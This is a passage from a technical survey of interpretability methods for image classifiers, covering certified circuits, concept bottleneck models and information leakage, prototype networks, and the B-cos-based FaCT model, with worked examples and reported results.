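Most methods find a circuit from a set of example images, and replacing a few of those images can change the circuit. In *Certified Circuits*, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) add a guarantee against this, which works with any method for finding circuits. They run the method on 1,000 random subsets of the images and keep only the components that are almost always selected. They applied this to ResNet-50, ResNet-101, a vision transformer and the language model GPT-2 Small.

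For the vision networks, they used 50 images per class, deleted each image with probability 0.6, and kept a channel if its selection rate was above 95%. The guarantee holds for up to r changes to the image set, where

r = ⌊log(1.5 − 0.95) / log 0.6⌋ = ⌊1.17⌋ = 1.

A change means adding, removing or replacing an image. The formula follows from the fact that each image is deleted with probability 0.6, so changing one image can lower a channel's selection rate by at most 40 percentage points, from 95% to 55%. A second change could lower the rate to 31%, below a majority.

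The paper's proof shows only that a certified channel would still be selected in a majority of subsets after such a change. This is weaker than the paper's claim that the channel remains certified. If someone repeated the procedure on the changed images, a channel selected in only 55% of subsets would miss the 95% threshold and disappear from the circuit. The guarantee also holds with 99.9% confidence rather than certainty because it relies on random subsets.

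More images allow larger guarantees. With 1,000 images per class, the guarantee for ResNet-101 circuits covered up to 59 changes, and the circuits still performed better than ordinary ones. In the vision networks, however, the guarantee applies to channels at the ends of a few blocks. The method then includes every existing connection between the selected channels without measuring any of them. Only the GPT-2 experiments certified connections.

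### Why a stable circuit can be wrong about the network

Stability shows that a circuit doesn't depend on the choice of a few images. This is necessary for trusting the circuit but not sufficient, because a method that always returned the first ten channels would be perfectly stable and explain nothing.

Anani and colleagues also measured how well the circuits work on their own. They set all other channels to zero and tested each circuit on images of its own class. These are the best results for ResNet-101 over all circuit sizes:

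| Images | Full network | Ordinary circuit | Certified circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 78% | 83% | 95% |
| ImageNet-A (photographs chosen because they fool classifiers) | 7% | 60% | 94% |

The researchers take this as evidence that certified circuits capture the concept better. But the circuits are poor explanations of the network on ImageNet-A. The network classifies about 7% of the images correctly and the circuit about 94%, so they must disagree on at least about 87%. A faithful explanation would reproduce the network's mistakes. Żukowska and colleagues' definition of faithfulness allows this disagreement, because it requires only that performance not fall by more than a small amount, and here it rises.

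The test also uses only images of the circuit's own class, so a "crocodile" circuit that classified every picture as a crocodile would score 100%. Testing the circuits on pictures of logs and lizards would show how much of the improvement comes from recognising crocodiles and how much from removing the evidence for other classes.

Certification can also make a circuit less complete. For "digital watch", the channels it left out responded mostly to hands, wrists and other things that often appear with watches. Removing these cues, which Anani and colleagues call spurious, may well give a better watch detector. But if the full network relies on wrists to recognise watches, an explanation that leaves them out hides a shortcut the user would want to find. Anani and colleagues warn against reading certified circuits as complete accounts of a model's behaviour.

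## Networks built so that the explanation is the computation

An explanation of an already trained network can be wrong. An alternative is to change the network so that it must compute its prediction from the concepts shown to the user. Concept bottleneck models use concepts that people have named, prototype networks use pieces of training images, and FaCT uses a learned dictionary.

### Concept bottleneck models

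Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, revived an older design for deep networks. The first part of the network, g, outputs one score for each named concept, such as "bone spur", and the second part, h, predicts the class from these scores alone. They build such a model by resizing one layer to have one unit per concept and training each unit on labels for its concept. A radiologist who thinks the bone spur is an artefact can overwrite its score and get a new prediction.

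"Concept Bottleneck Models" compares three ways to train a network with two parts: g, which predicts concepts from the image, and h, which predicts the label from those concepts. In independent training, h learns from the true concept labels. In sequential training, h learns from the concept scores of the already trained g. In joint training, both parts learn together by minimising the prediction error plus λ times the concept error. The tasks were identifying 200 bird species from 112 attributes and grading arthritis in knee X-rays from ten clinical concepts.

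| Model | Birds: wrong species | Knees: typical error in grades |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 24.0% | 0.435 |
| Sequential | 24.3% | 0.418 |
| Joint | 19.9% | 0.418 |
| Ordinary network | 17.5% | 0.441 |

The bottleneck reduced accuracy on the bird task but not on the knee task. The bird models got about 3% of the concepts wrong, compared with 9% for linear probes on the ordinary network.

### How other information leaks through

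Accurate concept scores can still carry information beyond the concept, which is called leakage. Suppose a model scores "striped" at 0.91 for zebras and 0.95 for tigers. Both scores correctly indicate stripes, but h can use the difference to tell the animals apart. In an example from *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025), a model encodes the name of a basketball team in its score for "young" and uses it to predict "male".

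Joint training encourages leakage, but Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues showed in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021) that leakage also happens without it. They removed all fours and fives from a set of handwritten digits and trained g to score "is a 4" and "is a 5". They then trained h separately to tell odd digits from even ones using those two scores. The correct label for both concepts was always "no", so h should have been right 50% of the time, but it was right 69% of the time. g gave some digits lower scores than others, and these differences followed the main way in which the digits vary.

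Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues (2026), in *CBM-Bench*, measure the leakage into a concept as

max(0, [I(ĉ; y) − I(c; y)] / H(y)),

where ĉ is the concept's score, c its true label and y the class. I is the mutual information, or how much one quantity reveals about another, and H(y) is the uncertainty about the class. In the digit example I(c; y) is zero, so everything the scores reveal about odd and even is leakage.

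*Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) introduces the measure and describes how leakage could harm a patient. Suppose a model recommends cancer treatment from a biopsy, using concepts such as tumour grade. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which none of the concepts cover, so the model may learn to encode evidence of spread in the score for grade. A clinician who corrects the grade then also overwrites that evidence, and the recommendation may change for a reason unrelated to grade.

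The obvious remedy is to pass h only a yes or no for each concept. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (Park, 2026) reports that this lowered accuracy from 67.5% to 67.3% on birds and from 39.3% to 38.0% on CIFAR-100. Park's model also uses binary concepts but learns which ones occur together, so correcting "black crown" also changes the probability of "black throat". It reached 72.4% on birds. Alshami and colleagues confirmed that binary concepts leak less than graded ones, but found that models using them often lose accuracy and are hard to train.

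Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) explain in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* that binary concepts don't stop every kind of leakage. In the standard version of the bird dataset, every photograph of a species has the same concept labels, and no two species have the same set of labels. A model could therefore recognise the species by any means, fill in the labels for that species, and then infer the species from those labels. The prediction would pass through the concepts without depending on whether the bird in the picture has them.

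There are signs that something like this happens. The standard labels match what an annotator noted in the individual photograph only about 82% of the time, because a leg may be hidden or a female may look different. Koh and colleagues' models nevertheless matched the standard labels about 97% of the time. Classifiers that Saralajew and colleagues trained on the annotators' notes identified at most 37.5% of species, while bottleneck models often exceed 70%. Part of this gap comes from noise, since only one person annotated each photograph. A photograph also contains degrees of evidence that a yes-or-no note leaves out.

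Saralajew and colleagues then replaced a ResNet-50 with a network in which each activation depends on only a small patch of the image. The accuracy of a classifier predicting species from the concept scores fell from 72% to 43%, which means that much of the information had come from outside the patch. Even in the restricted network, scores for the body, wings and tail often relied on the bird's head.

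A large concept layer creates another loophole. Suppose the layer before it has two activations, a₁ and a₂, and the class score of the original network is a₁. Give two "concepts" arbitrary weights:

c₁ = a₁ + a₂ and c₂ = a₁ − a₂.

A linear h can compute (c₁ + c₂)/2 = a₁ and reproduce the original score exactly, whatever the two concepts are named. *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) reports that, on CIFAR-100, bottlenecks made of random projections were about as accurate as bottlenecks of the same size with named concepts. High accuracy is therefore no evidence that the concept layer represents the concepts it names.

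*Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (Shi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) closes this loophole by removing the linear classifier. The model, which builds on CLIP, computes concept scores for the image and for each class name, then compares the two lists using only the few concepts that match most strongly. Its accuracy was on average 3.94% lower than CLIP's after training on the target dataset, and 9.84% lower without such training.

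### The case for allowing leakage

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that some leakage is necessary, because a list of concepts is rarely complete and a model that can use only the listed concepts will be inaccurate. The paper calls leakage benign if it supplies the missing information but leaves each concept in a known place where a user can correct it.

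To encourage this, he penalises the model for wrong predictions when all its concept scores have been replaced with the true labels. He tested the idea on bird classification using only 22 attributes. A model with 500 extra, unlabelled units reached 73.3% accuracy, compared with 47.6% for a model designed not to leak. The two recognised the concepts almost equally well, and the leaky model responded better to corrections. Without the penalty, some leaky models hardly responded to corrections.

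He also compared the five largest weights for each class in the two models. On average, 4.31 of the five belonged to the same concepts, nearly as many as for two training runs of the non-leaky model (4.45). But many small weights can add more to a class score than a few large ones. If every unit has an activation of 1, five concepts with weights of 2 contribute 10, while 500 extra units with weights of 0.1 contribute 50.

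Espinosa Zarlenga replies to such concerns that a partial explanation is still useful, and that a non-leaky model with the same concepts explains no more of the task. This is a fair defence of using the leaky model. But its predictions, unlike the non-leaky model's, can depend on more than the listed concepts, so users need to know how much of each prediction those concepts account for.

### Prototypes and the patches that represent them

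A prototype network compares an image with examples instead of named concepts. In ProtoPNet, which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2019, a prototype is a vector with one number per channel. The network measures how close each position in its last grid is to each prototype, and a linear layer turns the similarities into class scores. The user sees a patch of the new image next to a patch of a training image, and the explanation is that the two patches, such as two beaks, look alike.

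The match is part of the computation, but the image patches only illustrate it. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues point out that such methods usually find the patch by cropping the image or enlarging a coarse map. When receptive fields are large, the compared vectors can depend on pixels far outside the patch.

Suppose one activation at a position responds to the beak at that position and another responds to water elsewhere in the picture. The prototype's values for these two activations are (1, 3), so it comes from a bird with a hooked beak near water.

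| New image | Activations | Squared distance from prototype |
|---|---|---|
| Same beak, no water | (1, 0) | 9 |
| Different beak, water | (0, 3) | 1 |

The second image is the closer match, and the user would see two patches with different beaks and no water in either. One could detect this by covering everything outside the patch and checking whether the similarity changes. Limiting the receptive field would prevent it, but Saralajew and colleagues' bird examples show that a local score can still depend on the wrong part.

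### Adding prototypes to a trained network

Prototype networks need special training, and findings from them may not apply to ordinary classifiers. *Post-hoc Self-Explanation of CNNs* (Boubekki and Clemmensen, 2026) therefore adds prototypes to a trained ResNet-34 without changing its convolutions.

They first show that an ordinary CNN already has a kind of prototype. In a network that averages its last grid, the class score is the average dot product between the grid's vectors and the class's weights, as in the original class activation maps, so those weights can be called the class's prototype. But they represent the class poorly, since their average cosine similarity to the class's images was only about 0.5, an angle of about 60°. Training only requires the weights to separate the class from the others, not to point toward its images.

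Boubekki and Clemmensen replace the weights with the centres of clusters found by k-means within each class. In one version, the image gets the class of the nearest centre. In another, every position in the grid gets the class of its nearest centre, and the image gets the most common class among them.

| Version | STL10 (everyday objects) | Birds |
|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 86.1% | 79.1% |
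| Prototypes for whole images | 85.6% | 78.6% |
| Prototypes for positions, last block | 85.5% | 75.2% |
| Prototypes for positions, last three blocks | 77.9% | 52.8% |
| ProtoPNet | 72.7% | 66.4% |

Prototypes for whole images barely reduce accuracy, while adding earlier blocks gives more detailed maps but much worse predictions on birds. Even with similar error rates of 20.9% and 21.4%, two bird classifiers could disagree on up to 42% of the photographs. The real figure is probably much lower, because both use the same activations, but researchers would need to measure it before using the prototypes to explain the original classifier. The convolutions also remain unexplained, and the position maps still assume that each cell represents the pixels beneath it.

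In *Beyond Heatmaps*, Hossain, Amirli and colleagues (2026) also build on a frozen network. They find concepts by matrix factorisation, make each one a node in a graph, and train a small network to classify the image from the graph. On PH2, a set of 200 skin images, the method separated melanomas from moles with an AUC of 0.96, using an average of 2 of the 10 concepts, but the test set has only about 30 images. Each node also passes on the full activations of the patches that match its concept, so even two concepts give the classifier two long lists of numbers, which could leak a lot of information beyond the concepts themselves.

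### B-cos layers

FaCT, the network that Parchami-Araghi and colleagues designed, starts from the layers rather than the concepts. Its layers come from B-cos networks, which Böhle, Fritz and Schiele introduced in 2022. For an input a, an ordinary unit computes ReLU(w · a + b). A B-cos unit computes

(ŵ · a) × |cos(ŵ, a)|^(B−1),

where ŵ is the weight vector scaled to length one, cos(ŵ, a) is the cosine of the angle between weights and input, and B is a fixed exponent. There is no constant b.

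Suppose B = 2 and the input is (3, 4), which has length 5. A unit with weights (0.6, 0.8) points in the same direction as the input, so the cosine is 1 and the output is 5. A unit with weights (1, 0) has a dot product of 3 and a cosine of 0.6, so its output is 3 × 0.6 = 1.8. Because high outputs require a close match, training pushes the weights to resemble patterns in the input.

The cosine can also be treated as part of the weights:

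w̃(a) = |cos(ŵ, a)|^(B−1) ŵ, so that output = w̃(a) · a.

In the second case w̃ is (0.6, 0), and 0.6 × 3 = 1.8. For a given image, each layer therefore amounts to multiplication by a matrix, and so does a stack of layers. The matrix changes from image to image, which is why Parchami-Araghi and colleagues call the network dynamic-linear.

### From concepts to the class score and back to the pixels

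FaCT inserts a sparse autoencoder into a trained B-cos network. It leaves out the usual constants, so that

z = ReLU(Ea) and â = Dᵀz,

and keeps only the largest codes at each position, usually 8 to 32 of them. The rest of the network then runs on the rebuilt activations â instead of the originals. In most other uses of autoencoders, the dictionary only describes the activations, but here the prediction depends on it.

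Let u(p) be the effective weights between position p and the score of a class, and let dₖ be the dictionary direction of concept k. Then

score = Σₚ u(p) · â(p) = Σₚ u(p) · Σₖ zₖ(p) dₖ = Σₖ [Σₚ zₖ(p) (u(p) · dₖ)].

The expression in square brackets is concept k's contribution, and the contributions of all concepts add up to the score. For example, suppose there is only one position, where "wheel" has strength 3 and "window" has strength 1. Their directions are (1, 0) and (1, 2), so the rebuilt activations are (4, 2). If the effective weights for "bus" are (1, 0.5), the score is 5. "Wheel" contributes 3 × 1 = 3 and "window" contributes 1 × 2 = 2.

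The same reasoning works backwards. For a given image, the ReLU multiplies each code by 1 or 0, and so does the rule that keeps only the largest codes. The activations a are themselves a matrix times the pixels, so the total strength of a concept is

Σₚ zₖ(p) = Σᵢ mₖ(i) xᵢ,

where xᵢ is a pixel value and mₖ(i) its effective weight. The resulting map has the resolution of the image, so there is no coarse grid to enlarge.

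With autoencoders at two layers, the sums also show how much an earlier concept contributes to a later one. In one image, an early "curve" concept contributed 2.9% of the activation of a later "wheel" concept, and "yellow" contributed 4.3% of the score for "school bus". Since all classes share the same concepts, a user can compare how each concept contributed to the scores of two classes. When FaCT mistook a basketball photograph for volleyball, concepts for balls, jerseys and limbs contributed to both scores, and other concepts contributed to only one.

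### What FaCT costs and how its concepts performed

Parchami-Araghi and colleagues added the autoencoder to two CNNs and a vision transformer, and accuracy on ImageNet fell by less than 3% at every layer they report. The baseline was the same B-cos network without an autoencoder, so these figures don't include any accuracy lost by switching from an ordinary CNN to B-cos layers. The extra computing time was negligible.

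They also propose the C²-score, which measures whether a concept picks out similar things in different images. For each image, the score averages DINOv2 features over the pixels, weighted by the concept's map. It then averages the cosine similarity between the results for pairs of images and subtracts the similarity obtained with random maps. Without the subtraction, concepts that occur in only one class would have an unfair advantage, because random maps score about 0.40 on images of a single class and almost 0 on images of all classes.

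At the third of four blocks in a DenseNet, FaCT's concepts had a consistency score of 0.39, compared with 0.11 for the B-cos network's channels. The score relies on DINOv2, so it may not match people's judgments of consistency. But in a study with 38 participants, each person's ratings of the concepts correlated positively with the score, and for 20 of them the correlation was above 0.7.

In that study, people saw the ten images that most activated a concept and rated how interpretable it was, from 1 to 5. They rated FaCT's concepts much higher than the channels. Adding the pixel maps raised ratings further, by about 0.5 for early layers. The evidence for the maps is weaker, because the published comparison covers only concepts that scored 2.5 or less without them. Different people rated the two versions, about four for each, so some unusually low ratings would have risen even without the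 maps. Participants judged only whether a concept made sense to them, not how the network used it.

The deletion tests do concern the network. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues removed concepts in order of their contribution, for 400 images from 50 classes. Class scores and accuracy fell faster than with rankings based on gradients or on Sobol indices, which estimate importance from many random combinations of concepts. The Sobol ranking was at a disadvantage because, with thousands of concepts, the researchers could run only 4 sets of combinations instead of the usual 32. Even those required more than 32,000 runs of the network per image.

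In an early block, accuracy collapsed after only a few deletions because a small set of concepts was active in every image and contributed to every decision. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues suspect that these concepts represent the average activations, which an ordinary autoencoder can store in its constants. FaCT has no constants, so it may have represented the average as concepts instead. When the researchers protected these concepts from deletion, accuracy no longer collapsed suddenly, but FaCT's ranking still did better than the others. A concept that contributes to every decision does little to help a user understand any one of them, however large its contribution.

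### What an exact sum leaves open

FaCT's sums explain the rebuilt network, not the one it replaces, so they can't help a hospital that wants to know whether its existing skin-cancer classifier relies on rulers in the photos. Defenders answer that people should use the rebuilt network for the predictions too. This is reasonable when they can choose the model, because the loss of accuracy is small. Otherwise, they still have to rely on methods that explain a finished network.

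An exact sum is also not the only possible one. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues note that any piecewise-linear function is dynamic-linear. In an ordinary ReLU network without constants, input × gradient therefore gives exact sums too, despite its noisy maps. Even a single B-cos unit allows more than one split. Here is the earlier unit with weights (1, 0) and input (3, 4):

| | First input | Second input | Total |
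|---|---|---|---|
| B-cos contributions | 1.8 | 0 | 1.8 |
| Integrated gradients from zero | 2.95 | −1.15 | 1.8 |
| Change in output if the input is set to zero | −1.8 | +1.2 | |

Both splits are exact, but they disagree about the second input. The B-cos split gives it a contribution of 0. Removing it, however, would raise the output from 1.8 to 3, because the remaining input would match the weights perfectly. The B-cos split leaves out this effect because it treats the effective weights as fixed, even though they depend on the input.

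The B-cos split uses the weights the network applied to the image, and the deletion tests suggest it ranks concepts well in practice. A contribution of 30% is therefore good evidence that a concept matters, but the score wouldn't necessarily fall by 30% without that concept.

The concepts in the dictionary also depend partly on the number of active codes chosen for training. When Parchami-Araghi and colleagues compared autoencoders trained with different numbers, the stability of the directions was 0.70 to 0.76. Even if the sums are exact for each network with its own autoencoder, two versions of FaCT with nearly the same accuracy might give different reasons for the same prediction, and a user would have no grounds for treating either as the reason the photograph shows a school bus.

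Finally, the concepts may not have names. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues acknowledge this, and participants gave some concepts low ratings. The researchers used CLIP-Dissect to name the concepts in the basketball photograph, picking the best of three suggestions for each. This gave "balls" for the concept for balls, but "flexible" for the one for limbs. They argue that requiring concepts to match a list of human terms would prevent an explanation from showing what the network uses, and the leakage in concept bottleneck models supports this argument. They leave open whether a network with only interpretable concepts could be equally accurate.
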